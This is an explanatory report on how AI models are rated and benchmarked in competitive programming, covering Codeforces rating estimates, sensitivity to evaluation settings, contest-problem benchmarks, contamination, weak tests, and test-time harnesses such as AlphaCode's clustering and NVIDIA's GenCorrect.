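In February 2026, Google announced a Codeforces rating of 3455 for *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the test covered 222 problems from contests held between April and October 2025. It included only problems that the contest site CLIST rated above 1500, and the model had one attempt at each. The document does not include a formula for converting the results into a rating, so it is unclear whether Google used human standings or problem difficulties.

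In April, DeepSeek listed Codeforces ratings of 3206 for its V4-Pro model in its most intensive mode, 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3052 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to ForkLog's *DeepSeek unveils a rival to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini*, DeepSeek said that 3206 would rank 23rd among active human programmers. V4-Pro's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4 is smaller than CodeElo's uncertainty of about 50 points, so it is weak evidence that V4-Pro was better. Even if the lead were exact, it would give V4-Pro only a 55% chance of finishing ahead of GPT-5.4 in a given round.

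Four of the ratings in this history come from noticeably different tests:

| System | Contest material | Attempts per problem | Treatment of speed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 10 large rounds, December 2021 | 10 | Simulated submission times | 1238 |
| o1-mini on CodeElo | 54 rounds, May to November 2024, no Division 1 | 8 | All programs submitted in the first minute | 1578 |
| o3, early version | 12 rounds, December 2023 to August 2024, top divisions | 10, chosen from 1,162 programs | Median score of human solvers | 2724 |
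| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 222 problems rated above 1500, April to October 2025 | 1 | Not stated | 3455 |

The rise from 1238 to 3455 is far too large for these differences to explain. AlphaCode finished behind more than half the field, while a rating of 3455 would put a contestant near the very top. Smaller gaps are less reliable, such as the 249 points between Gemini 3 Deep Think and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which may reflect differences in testing rather than ability because two companies ran the tests. Comparisons are safer within one study, such as CodeElo, which tested 33 models on the same contests under the same rules.

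A rating of 3455 was still below the best human ratings, which reach 4009 in Quan and colleagues' list from November 2024. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the model would have had about a 4% chance of finishing above the person rated 4009 in a round. An estimated Codeforces rating relies on very few opponents at that level, whereas AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final compared OpenAI's system directly with top human competitors.

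### How far the settings can move a rating

DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its R1 model and later gave 1530 for the same version. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, cite this case as a reason to test how much the evaluation affects a rating. They started with 79 Codeforces rounds from February to September 2025 and kept the 37 whose problems they could check completely on their own computers, which left 260 problems.

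Codeforces does not release its hidden tests, so the researchers built replacements. They took 649 sample tests from the site and had an AI model write difficult extra inputs, for a total of 13,691 tests. The correct outputs came from official solutions. For problems with several valid answers, another model wrote a program to check submitted answers.

The experiments tested five models (DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235b, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini) on eight of the 37 rounds, two from each division.

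| What changed | Largest difference in rating | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which a model's programs went to the judge | 394 | Qwen3 235b in one Division 2 round |
| Division of the contests | 1,122 | DeepSeek v3.1, Division 2 against Division 4 |
| Repeating the whole test | 349 | MiniMax-M2, average over the eight rounds |

Submission order matters because a model may write several programs for a problem, some right and some wrong, and each wrong one submitted before a correct one reduces the score. The figure of 394 is the difference between submitting a correct program first and submitting all the wrong ones first. Typical differences were much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average was 17 points with three programs per problem and rose to 70 with more.

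*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a small NVIDIA model, uses the expected penalty over random submission orders instead of choosing one order. It tested the model on 40 rounds from January to July 2025, with up to eight programs per problem. If two of eight programs are correct, a random order gives an average of two failed attempts before the first success, compared with none in the best order and six in the worst.

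The contest effect is harder to interpret. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, but each average came from only two rounds, and its two Division 2 ratings were 2242 and 1898. Some of the 1,122-point difference must be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues also picked out the largest gap among many comparisons, which makes an extreme value more likely.

The effect of contest choice on ratings depends on the model. The weaker models in CodeElo generally got higher ratings from easier rounds. Kimi K2 showed the opposite pattern, with a rating of 2388.5 in Division 1, the hardest, and 1500.5 in Division 4, the easiest. MiniMax-M2 also got 1500.5 in Division 4, although it was 334 points behind Kimi K2 in Division 1. Hard rounds are poor at separating weak models, and easy rounds may have the same problem with strong ones.

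Estimated ratings varied between runs with the same setup. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in its first run, 1503 in its second and 1483 in its third, while Kimi K2's average stayed within 30 points. The largest difference in a single contest was 1348 points, when DeepSeek v3.1 solved one Division 1 problem in one run and none in another. The rank of a contestant who solves nothing is consistent with almost any very low rating, so solving one problem can change the estimate greatly.

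The replacement tests may accept programs that Codeforces would reject, which could raise all the ratings. This is a less serious problem for comparisons between runs or submission orders that use the same tests. The experiments do not show why R1's rating fell by 499 points. A different set of contests could have caused the whole drop, as could a combination of smaller changes.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that researchers use a standard procedure to fix the contests and submission order, look for other factors that could distort the result, and run each model several times. They also ask for full reporting of the settings and advise against comparing ratings in isolation. OpenAI's report on o3 comes close to full reporting, listing every contest and problem, the number of correct programs out of 1,162, and the number of failed submissions. A reader could use that list to recalculate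 the rating under different assumptions.

### AI help and changes in the human field

All these estimates rely on human ratings that AI tools may have started to affect. Codeforces restricts the use of AI in its contests, and Quan and colleagues cite this rule when they say that researchers should use CodeElo only on past rounds. AtCoder also restricts AI use and tightened its rules in 2026. These rules show that organisers saw a problem, but they don't show how many contestants break them.

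By late 2024, contestants had the opportunity to cheat with AI. In December 2021, AlphaCode performed worse than the median entrant, so AI help could hardly have distorted the standings used to rate it. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, and CodeElo rated it above nearly 90% of human participants. From then on, most people on the site could have improved their results by copying its answers, though these ratings don't measure how many did.

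If people did get help, the first effect would probably be to make AI ratings too low. In the four-person example, the model finished below one person and got a rating of 2815. If the person rated 1800 secretly used a stronger AI system and also finished above the model, the model's estimate would fall to 2400, even though its work was the same. If the cheater kept getting help and reached a rating of 3000, the same standings would give the model about 2735. Ratings based on problem difficulty could also become less accurate, since extra solves would make the problems look easier than they were for unaided people.

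Published percentiles suggest that the Codeforces population did change. DeepMind placed a rating of 1238 in the top 28% of recently active users in early 2022. In Quan and colleagues' list from November 2024, about 39% of participants rated higher than that. Some of the difference may come from how each source counted users. The same list disagrees sharply with OpenAI's percentiles at the low end, though the two are close elsewhere:

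| Rating | Percentile according to OpenAI | Percentile in the November 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| 808 | 11th | 31st |
| 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| 1673 | 89th | 92nd |
| 2214 | 98th | 99th |

The close agreement around 1258 makes it more likely that the change since 2022 was real. AI help is unlikely to explain most of it. OpenAI estimated GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, at only 808, and its first model above 1238, o1-preview, appeared two months before Quan and colleagues collected their list. A change in who competes, or a gradual inflation of ratings, is more plausible. Either way, a given rating represented a different standing in 2022 than in 2024.

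AI help is suspected of affecting ratings in 2025 and 2026, when much stronger models were available, but this has not been shown. AtCoder has complained about AI's influence on short heuristic contests and is well placed to judge it, but those contests had allowed AI and use a separate rating system. A stronger test would follow students who compete both online and in supervised contests, such as ICPC regionals. If their online ratings rose but their supervised results against a stable group did not improve, outside help would be a likely cause. Researchers could also run a model with frozen weights on each new season of Codeforces rounds. If its placing fell steadily, the human field would have become stronger relative to the model, but researchers would need the supervised results to tell whether people had improved on their own.

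## Benchmarks built from past contest problems

For everyday testing, researchers prefer a fixed set of past contest problems, which they can run on any model as often as they like. A live contest happens only once, and a Codeforces rating depends on who entered the chosen rounds. Well-known benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 include ICPC-Eval, LiveCodeBench Pro, Humanity's Last Code Exam, LiveOIBench and InteractBench. AI scores on such benchmarks have risen so fast that results from mid-2025 are a poor guide to current models. Scores depend on the quality of the tests and on whether the solutions were in a model's training data.

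### From 139 problems to 118

*ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with 139 problems from eleven ICPC contests, eight of them regionals and three World Finals or continental finals. Most of the contests took place between October and December 2024, which made it less likely that models had trained on the problems.

Xu and colleagues first removed eight problems that relied on pictures, required the program to exchange messages with the judge, or had no standard solution. Another 25 needed special judges because they accept many answers or call for decimal numbers as output. For example, if the warehouse's owner wanted a plan that moves all the parcels in as few trolley trips as possible, a special judge would have to check that every parcel appears exactly once, no trip is too heavy and the number of trips equals the known minimum. The researchers wrote special judges for 12 of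 the 25 problems and dropped the other 13, which left 118.

Leaving out some contest problems can bias a benchmark. Problems with special judges made up nearly a fifth of the original contests but only a tenth of ICPC-Eval. If models solve these problems less often than others, the benchmark overstates how well they would do in the contests.

Judging sites rarely publish their hidden tests, so the researchers made their own. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one program to generate random inputs and another to generate edge cases, such as extreme values. The researchers took the correct outputs from a solution that the judging site QOJ had accepted. They then ran three programs that had failed on QOJ. If the new tests did not reproduce those failures, the model rewrote its generators.

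ICPC-Eval's main score, Refine@5, is the share of problems a model solves within five attempts. After each failed attempt, the model receives feedback. If it failed a hidden test, the feedback gives only the type of error, such as "time limit exceeded", as in a real contest. In the first results, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, solving 34 problems (28.8%). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 22.0% and GPT-4o 3.4%. Geometry was especially hard. Of the 17 geometry problems, o3-mini solved three, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one, and the other models solved none.

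Xu and colleagues compared the models with medal-winning human teams. Gold medallists solved an average of 7.5 problems per contest, silver medallists 5.3 and bronze medallists 4.0, compared with 3.1 for o3-mini. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the original contests averaged 12.6 problems, while the benchmark kept an average of only 10.7, and the human averages presumably include the missing ones. However, the models did not have a five-hour time limit or have to share a computer with teammates.

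*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro has since raised the best score to 48.3%. That is 57 problems, or 5.2 per contest, about the same as a silver medallist. If the model also solved 48% of the 21 missing problems, it would average 6.1 per contest. The claim that leading models fall short of any ICPC medal was true on this benchmark in June 2025 but is now out of date.

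### Four other designs

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the size and judging method of each benchmark. Some benchmarks add problems regularly, so their sizes change.

| Benchmark | Problems | Sources | Interactive problems | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC-Eval | 118 | ICPC | None | Local |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 584 | Codeforces, ICPC, IOI | 21 | Local |
| Humanity's Last Code Exam | 235 | ICPC World Finals, IOI | Uses another definition | Remote |
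| LiveOIBench | 403 | Informatics olympiads | 23 | Local |
| InteractBench | 322 | Codeforces, AtCoder, IOI, ICPC | 322 | Local |

*LiveCodeBench Pro* continually adds new problems, and olympiad medallists label each one by the type of algorithm it needs. It uses problem difficulty to compare models with humans on the Codeforces rating scale. Wang and colleagues tested several generations of models on its 167 problems from the second quarter of 2025, with one program per problem. The table shows those scores beside the same models' results on ICPC-Eval.

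| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro | ICPC-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.5% | 14.4% |
| o4-mini, high setting | 59.3% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 58.1% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 48.3% |

In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues reported higher LiveCodeBench Pro scores for two newer open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro (78.2%) and GLM-5.2 (83.8%). They ran the models themselves, possibly on a different selection of problems, so the 12-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro is approximate.

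A total score can also hide weakness on the hardest problems. Of the 167 problems, 97 are easy, 57 are medium and 13 are hard. A model could solve every easy and medium problem, fail every hard one and still score 92%. The score on the hard problems alone is therefore a better measure of whether models have caught up with the best contestants.

Humanity's Last Code Exam takes its problems from the ICPC World Finals and the IOI, the two contests in which AI systems have had their most publicised successes. Like CodeElo, it sends programs to remote judges. This gives it the original hidden tests but makes large experiments awkward, since sites such as Codeforces limit how often people can submit and prohibit automated submissions. Its "interactive" category, unlike InteractBench's, covers tasks in which a contestant writes a function for the organisers' program to call, a common format at the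 IOI. "Last exam" is no longer a good description of these problems, since OpenAI got a full score at the 2025 World Finals and NVIDIA beat the top human at the 2026 IOI.

LiveOIBench uses tasks from informatics olympiads, gives partial credit for subtasks and compares models directly with the original contestants. GPT-5 did best of the 34 models first tested, at about the 82nd percentile, which would earn silver under the IOI's medal rules. The strongest open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, reached only the 60th. NVIDIA's system has since passed the gold threshold easily, but it chose among many programs for each task, so its score isn't directly comparable with a single model's percentile.

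### Contamination

Keeping a contest problem out of a training set is difficult because contestants post solutions and other sites republish the problem, sometimes with different wording. When NVIDIA prepared the training data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, it removed about 24% of its coding problems as duplicates of others in the collection. It looked for shared phrases and for matching sample inputs and outputs. Matching samples can reveal a copy even if someone has rewritten the problem's text.

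Evaluators have several defences. *ICPC-Eval* used contests whose solutions one judging site published only as images and protected against automated copying, but the same solutions could have appeared as text elsewhere. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on an earlier family of NVIDIA models, gives accuracy only for problems released after the models' training data ended in August 2024. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI likewise used only Codeforces rounds held after the cutoff for both initial training and reinforcement learning data. It also searched for test problems in the training data by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

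The usual test for contamination compares a model's success on problems from before and after its cutoff. A drop at the cutoff is suspicious, but the newer problems may simply be harder. Comparing two models with different cutoffs helps to separate these explanations, as in this invented example:

| Model | Problems from 2024 | Problems from 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, training data to the end of 2024 | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
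| B, training data to the end of 2025 | 65% | 60% | −5 points |

Both models could have seen the 2024 problems, but only B could have seen those from 2025. Harder problems in 2025 should lower both scores, so they would not easily explain why A's score fell 15 points more than B's. However, B may be better at hard problems, which researchers can check by comparing only problems that people found equally difficult. A different mix of topics or a change of source, for example from Codeforces to ICPC, could also cause a drop.

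Published checks on these benchmarks have mostly found little contamination. LiveOIBench examined release dates, how familiar the tasks were to the models, and similarities between the models' code and existing solutions, and found minimal evidence of contamination. ALE-Bench found similar results for heuristic problems. For InteractBench, Li and colleagues calculated six models' average success on all problems from a given year onwards, then moved the starting year forward. The averages changed gradually, with no sudden drop.

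Li and colleagues' method could miss a real effect because each average includes all later years. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of problems from each year from 2019 to 2025, and a model solves 60% of those from before 2025 and 30% of those from 2025. Comparing the two periods directly would show the success rate falling by half. Li and colleagues' average would fall gradually from 56% with a starting year of 2019 to 50% for 2023, then to 45% for 2024 and 30% for 2025. Only the last drop would look unusual, and the 2025 figure would be based on the fewest problems. A smooth curve is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect in the middle of the period than against one at the end.

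Results from live contests are better evidence that memorised solutions do not explain the recent progress. NVIDIA's system first attempted the 2026 IOI tasks before their release, and it scored slightly higher on them than on the 2025 tasks, which may have been in its underlying model's training data. If training on the 2025 tasks had raised that year's score much, the 2026 score should have been lower, unless other changes to the system offset the difference.

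Contamination still makes it hard to track progress on a fixed benchmark, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the answers. o3-mini came out within a few months of most of ICPC-Eval's contests, while Gemini 3 Pro came out about a year after them. Some of the rise from 28.8% to 48.3% could come from exposure to the problems or their solutions. Xu and colleagues say they can add new contests annually, but scores from different years would then be hard to compare, as World Finals solve counts are, because the problems would not be equally difficult.

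### Tests that accept bad programs

A fresh problem is of little use if its tests accept incorrect solutions. Random inputs are especially likely to miss slow programs. Suppose a contestant solves the warehouse problem by writing their own quicksort, which repeatedly picks one parcel and divides the others into lighter and heavier ones. If the program always picks the first parcel, it needs a few million comparisons to sort a shuffled list of 200,000. On a list already in order, it needs about 20 billion, because each pick separates only one parcel from the rest. A random generator would almost never produce such a list, so its tests would accept a program that the real judge would reject.

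Researchers can measure the size of this problem by running programs whose official verdicts are known. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company StepFun on one of its models, describes such a check for 53 Codeforces problems. StepFun's tests passed every accepted program but caught only 92.45% of the failed ones, missing about 7.5%. The percentage matches 49 out of 53, which suggests that StepFun checked one failed program per problem and missed four. With so few programs, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

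StepFun used many small inputs to check correctness and large random ones to check speed. It also studied "hacks", inputs that Codeforces users had used to break each other's programs. For some problems it used stress testing, generating inputs until a correct program and a faulty one gave different results. A benchmark with only random tests would probably miss more faulty programs than StepFun's tests did.

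If a model's true success rate is p and the tests accept a fraction f of faulty programs, the measured rate is

$$p + (1 - p)f$$

If 7.5% of wrong solutions pass the tests, a true solve rate of 40% is measured as 44.5%, and a true rate of 90% as 90.75%. Weak tests therefore raise the scores of weaker models more, which makes the gaps between models look smaller.

Repeated attempts can multiply the error. If each faulty program had an independent 7.5% chance of passing the tests, a model that never wrote a correct program would still have a pass@8 of 46%. In practice, the errors are likely to cluster in a few problems with poor tests. If the tests for four of the 53 problems accepted every program and the rest were perfect, the same model would score 7.5% however often it tried. The two cases have the same average error but very different effects on pass@8, so reports that use this measure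 should include how their tests perform on known failures.

Xu and colleagues' check doesn't establish their claim that ICPC-Eval's tests have no false positives (faulty programs that the tests accept). Tests that missed 10% of faulty programs at random would still catch all three rejected programs used in the check 73% of the time. Li and colleagues used a tougher check for InteractBench. For each problem, they collected 15 accepted programs and 30 that should fail, half of them human submissions and half with deliberately introduced faults. Tests that missed 10% of such programs would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time. AI models wrote the first versions of these tests, and after three rounds of automated correction, human experts still had to fix the tests for 31 of the 322 problems.

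Older benchmarks have similar error rates. Quan and colleagues cite an estimate for CodeContests in which far more of the passing programs were too slow than wrong, so tests can be worse at catching slow programs than incorrect ones. ICPC-Eval, InteractBench and StepFun's set avoid some of this by enforcing time limits, but a time limit catches an inefficient program only if the tests include inputs that make it run too long.

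### When a benchmark stops separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. The early coding tests HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short functions, were saturated before most of the contest benchmarks appeared. LiveCodeBench, which is older than LiveCodeBench Pro and has easier problems from AtCoder and LeetCode, was approaching saturation too. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini were less than a point apart on LiveCodeBench (67.4% and 66.7%) but 17 points apart on ICPC-Eval (28.8% and 11.8%). By early 2026, Step 3.5 Flash had reached 86.4% on a later version of LiveCodeBench.

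Test errors can make a benchmark saturate below 100%. If its judge wrongly rejects the correct answers to 3% of problems, even a perfect model can't score above 97%. Scores also vary by chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved seven more of ICPC-Eval's 118 problems than o4-mini, and that lead could well be partly luck.

Whether a set of problems is saturated depends on the system attempting it. OpenAI's entry solved all twelve problems from the 2025 World Finals. Ficek and colleagues later gave the same problems to open-weight models and measured how many each would solve with one program per problem. DeepSeek V4-Pro averaged 69.6%, or 8.4 problems, just below the human gold cutoff of nine. The set can still distinguish between ordinary models that get one attempt, even though it can't measure further improvement in a system like OpenAI's.

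Developers still use contest problems. Google and DeepSeek published Codeforces ratings in 2026. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), a report on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 models, uses five complete ICPC contests from September to November 2025, including the World Finals. The strongest Seed 2.0 model solved 73.02% of the problems, with eight independent attempts at each and no tools or feedback. According to the report, this would have earned gold in all five contests. That claim compares solve counts, because a model writing eight programs outside the contest has no real penalty time. The five contests also show how developers can replace a saturated collection with harder, newer problems with little effort.

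StepFun made its own benchmark from Codeforces Division 2 rounds, and its model solved 86.1% of the problems in C++. StepFun warns that the best models now do so well in these rounds that ratings calculated from the rounds may be outliers. Some results also changed considerably with the programming language. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 81.6% in C++ but 66.5% in Python, even though StepFun doubled the time limit for Python programs.

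Contest scores now appear alongside scores on tests of longer tasks. The summary of StepFun's report lists LiveCodeBench with Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model works through a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software tools in customer service. The company also tested its model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. The model scored 86.4% on LiveCodeBench and 51.0% on Terminal-Bench, so it had far more room to improve on Terminal-Bench.

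### Interactive problems

Leading models still had difficulty with interactive problems when Li and colleagues tested them for InteractBench, published in August 2026. In these problems, the judge holds back some information, and the program has to ask for it within a limited number of queries. Most contest benchmarks include few or no interactive problems because a file of fixed inputs and outputs isn't enough to test them. Testing requires an interactor, a program that answers each query and checks that the contestant's program follows the rules.

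Suppose the judge hides the list 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the program must find the position of the third zero. It can query the sum of any stretch of the list. The first four entries sum to 2, so they contain two zeros, and the third zero must be in the second half. The fifth and sixth entries sum to 1, so one of them is the third zero. A final query shows that the fifth entry is 0, so the answer is 5. Halving the range each time takes three queries here and about 20 for a list of a million entries. A program that queried every entry would exceed the query limit.

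Some interactors don't fix the hidden answer in advance. They may change it during the run, as long as it remains consistent with every reply so far, so a program that relies on a lucky guess will fail.

Li and colleagues tested 16 model configurations, with these results for the two best:

| Model and attempts | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, one program | 80.3% | 51.2% | 36.7% | 55.4% |
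| Gemini 3 Pro, five programs | 96.1% | 71.6% | 59.7% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.2, one program | 74.2% | 53.0% | 34.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2, five programs | 92.1% | 69.0% | 49.2% | 70.5% |

The percentages fit a set of 298 problems, which is the full 322 minus the 24 from the IOI. InteractBench gives no human baseline, so a score of 36.7% on hard problems could be better or worse than a good contestant's.

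About 62% of the two leading models' failures were ordinary wrong answers. Another 24% to 26% came from breaking the format of the exchange or using too many queries. Some weaker results had more basic causes. In 40% of gpt-oss-120b's failures, the program was stuck waiting, and the researchers' examples suggest that the model sometimes treated the task as an ordinary one and wrote a program that made no queries. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 15.9% of the problems with one program per problem, and a fifth of its failures were programs that did not compile. It had solved 72.2% of StepFun's Codeforces problems in C++, so its InteractBench score probably doesn't reflect its general ability at contests.

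Li and colleagues gave the programs all the data at the start for 150 of the problems to find out how much the hidden information matters.

| Model | All data given | Data hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ordinary version | 36.7% | 14.7% |

Hiding the data lowered each score by 22 to 26 points, but revealing the data can remove a problem's main difficulty. In the third-zero problem, a program that could see the list would only have to count. People would also find that version much easier, so the drop doesn't mean that models are unusually bad at interaction. A fairer test would compare interactive and ordinary problems that human contestants solved equally often.

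Both leading models in these tests date from late 2025. The OpenAI system that solved every problem in AtCoder's algorithm final in July 2026 was newer and used more computing power, so the InteractBench scores probably understate what the best systems can do now. The scores still show where an ordinary model from late 2025 had room to improve, even though it could solve most easy contest problems within five attempts.

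## Experiments on attempts, feedback and computing

On InteractBench, Gemini 3 Pro solved 55% of the problems when it wrote one program for each and 75% when it wrote five. A score also depends on the harness, the software that runs a model's programs and decides which ones to submit. Researchers have found that changing either the budget of attempts or the harness can double the same model's score.

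### From 200 programs to ten submissions

If each program independently has a 2% chance of being correct, 200 programs have about a 98% chance of including a correct one, according to the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k. But only about four of the 200 would be correct, and contests limit or penalise submissions. Ten programs picked at random would include a correct one 18% of the time, and 50 would do so 64% of the time. Generating more programs helps only if the system can tell which ones are promising, because a random pick from 100,000 programs is no more likely to be correct than a random pick from 200.

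DeepMind's AlphaCode was an early attempt to solve this problem. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* defines a measure called n@k, the share of problems a system solves when it writes k programs for each problem and submits n of them. If the system submits all k, n@k equals pass@k, so pass@k is the highest score that any method of choosing which programs to submit could achieve.

AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++. DeepMind put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts to make the programs more varied. The system ran each program on the sample tests in the problem statement and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. No program passed for roughly a tenth of the problems.

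Suppose AlphaCode wrote 100,000 programs and ten were correct. Filtering would leave about 1,000 programs, including all ten correct ones, so the share of correct programs would rise from 0.01% to 1%. If ten of the remaining programs were submitted at random, there would still be only about a 10% chance that at least one was correct.

AlphaCode therefore grouped the remaining programs by behaviour. A separate model wrote new test inputs, and programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into the same cluster. This doesn't require knowing the right outputs. The system then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to ten in total. DeepMind explained that this worked because correct programs tend to give the same outputs, while programs can be wrong in many ways. With ten submissions, the best version solved 34.2% of a set of held-out problems, although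 the tests for that set accepted many slow programs.

### OpenAI's hand-built strategy and o3

OpenAI used a more elaborate version of this method for o1-ioi, its entry at the 2024 IOI. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and clustered them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs. It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on earlier olympiads. The system then cycled through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted programs for each. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it rejected programs for a harder one if they disagreed with the known solution on the easier subtask's inputs.

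*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares the result with those from other ways of using the same programs, and with the result of o3, which OpenAI tested on the same tasks after the contest. The gold medal threshold was about 360 points.

| System and method of choosing | Submissions per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
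| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, programs that used the most computing | 50 | 395.64 |

The strategy added 57 points to random choice, but o1-ioi's programs could have earned another 149 if the system had selected the best ones to submit. The resulting score of 362 would have been enough for a gold medal, but under the contest's rules o1-ioi finished near the middle of the field.

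o3 got a higher score with a much simpler method. It worked on whole tasks instead of separate subtasks and wrote 1,024 programs for each, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing. Even with 10,000 submissions per task, o1-ioi would have scored less, so o3 must have written better programs. It had also learned to do some of the checking itself. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple solution and compared its outputs with those of the fast one.

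OpenAI concludes that more reinforcement learning made the hand-built strategy unnecessary. The result shows that general training can achieve more than a harness tailored to one contest. But o3 still needed many attempts, and the comparison doesn't show how much higher it would have scored with o1-ioi's strategy. On Codeforces, that strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, and 285 of them came from its simplest step, rejecting programs that failed the public tests.

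### Choosing among 5,000 programs

A hand-built harness still made a large difference in late 2025. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tested one called GenCluster on the 2025 IOI tasks. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks. The researchers then tried several ways of choosing 50 submissions per task:

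| Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 300.10 |
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest-reasoned program from each cluster | 446.75 |

In the tournament, a program from each cluster played about ten matches against programs from other clusters. In each match, the model read both programs and picked the one it judged more likely to be correct. GenCluster then ranked the clusters by their wins. This scored almost 147 points more than random choice, without generating any new solutions.

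Two methods that had worked for earlier systems failed here. Starting with the largest clusters, as AlphaCode did, was no better than chance, probably because correct programs were too rare on these tasks to form large clusters. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning, which resembles OpenAI's rule for o3, was worse than chance when Samadi and colleagues applied it to all the programs, and helped only within a cluster. Selection methods therefore need testing with each new model and set of tasks.

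GenCluster's score rose from 332 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000. Writing the programs and running the tournament each took 7.3 billion tokens. The final score was about eight points above the gold threshold of 438.3 and came from a single run, so another run might have missed gold.

### NVIDIA's small model, from 130 to 468 points

In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues reported experiments that more clearly separate the effects of training from those of repeated attempts. They started with Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. It averaged 130 points on the 2025 IOI with one program per task.

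The researchers first trained the model to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They included more solutions to hard problems, as well as examples in which the stronger model improved an earlier attempt. This training raised the single-program score to 280, with most of the gain coming during the first of three passes through the data.

Reinforcement learning then added 11 points, for a score of 291. The model wrote 16 programs for each practice problem and received a reward of 1 for each program that earned full credit and 0 for each of the others. The method learns by comparing the 16 results, so it learns nothing if they are all the same. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, all 16 programs fail 72% of the time, which makes the hardest problems inefficient to learn from. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage raised the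 original model's score by only about 19 points in 30 training steps, so it was a poor substitute for good examples under NVIDIA's budget.

More attempts did not make up for the lack of training either. The original model scored 272 with up to 200 submissions per task, less than the trained model, Nano-CC, scored with one.

The last stage was GenCorrect, NVIDIA's harness for using feedback from the judge. Each round has four steps:

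1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a task, and the harness discards those that don't compile.
2. The harness picks ten programs with code that differs as much as possible. It prefers programs that look complete, but doesn't estimate whether they are correct.
3. It submits the ten and records the best score so far on each subtask.
4. It gives the model several earlier programs with their scores, and asks it to work on one subtask that it hasn't fully solved.

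In the warehouse problem, for example, the slow program might earn the 30 points for small inputs during the first round. The next prompt would include that program and its score and tell the model to try for the 70 points it had missed. After five rounds, the system has written up to 1,000 programs and used all 50 submissions.

Nano-CC scored 361 after one round and 468 after five, passing the gold threshold in the fourth. Not all of the rise came from feedback, because every round also added 200 programs and ten submissions. Comparing the final score with the score from 50 submissions selected from 1,000 independently written programs would show how much the feedback contributed.

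The researchers ran the same tests on the general version of Ultra-CC, the large model that NVIDIA later adapted for the 2026 olympiad. They had trained it only by imitation.

| Budget per task | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 291 | 304 |
| 200 programs, all submitted | 461 | 505 |
| One GenCorrect round: 200 programs, 10 submitted | 361 | 344 |
| Five GenCorrect rounds: 1,000 programs, 50 submitted | 468 | 502 |

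Which model does better depends on the number of attempts and rounds of feedback. Ultra-CC led Nano-CC by 13 points with one program each, trailed by 17 after one round of GenCorrect, and led by 34 after five. Ultra-CC's 200 programs included better solutions than Nano-CC's, but the harness left out more of them when it picked the first ten, which later rounds made up for.

GenCorrect also needed far fewer tokens than GenCluster. Ultra-CC's answers averaged about 90,000 tokens in the single-program test. At that length, 6,000 programs for the six tasks would take about 540 million tokens, compared with GenCluster's 14.6 billion. GenCorrect used fewer tokens partly because it gave the model whole tasks instead of generating thousands of programs for every subtask. The difference in computing was smaller than the difference in tokens, because Ultra-CC is much larger than gpt-oss-120b and needs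 more computing to produce each token.

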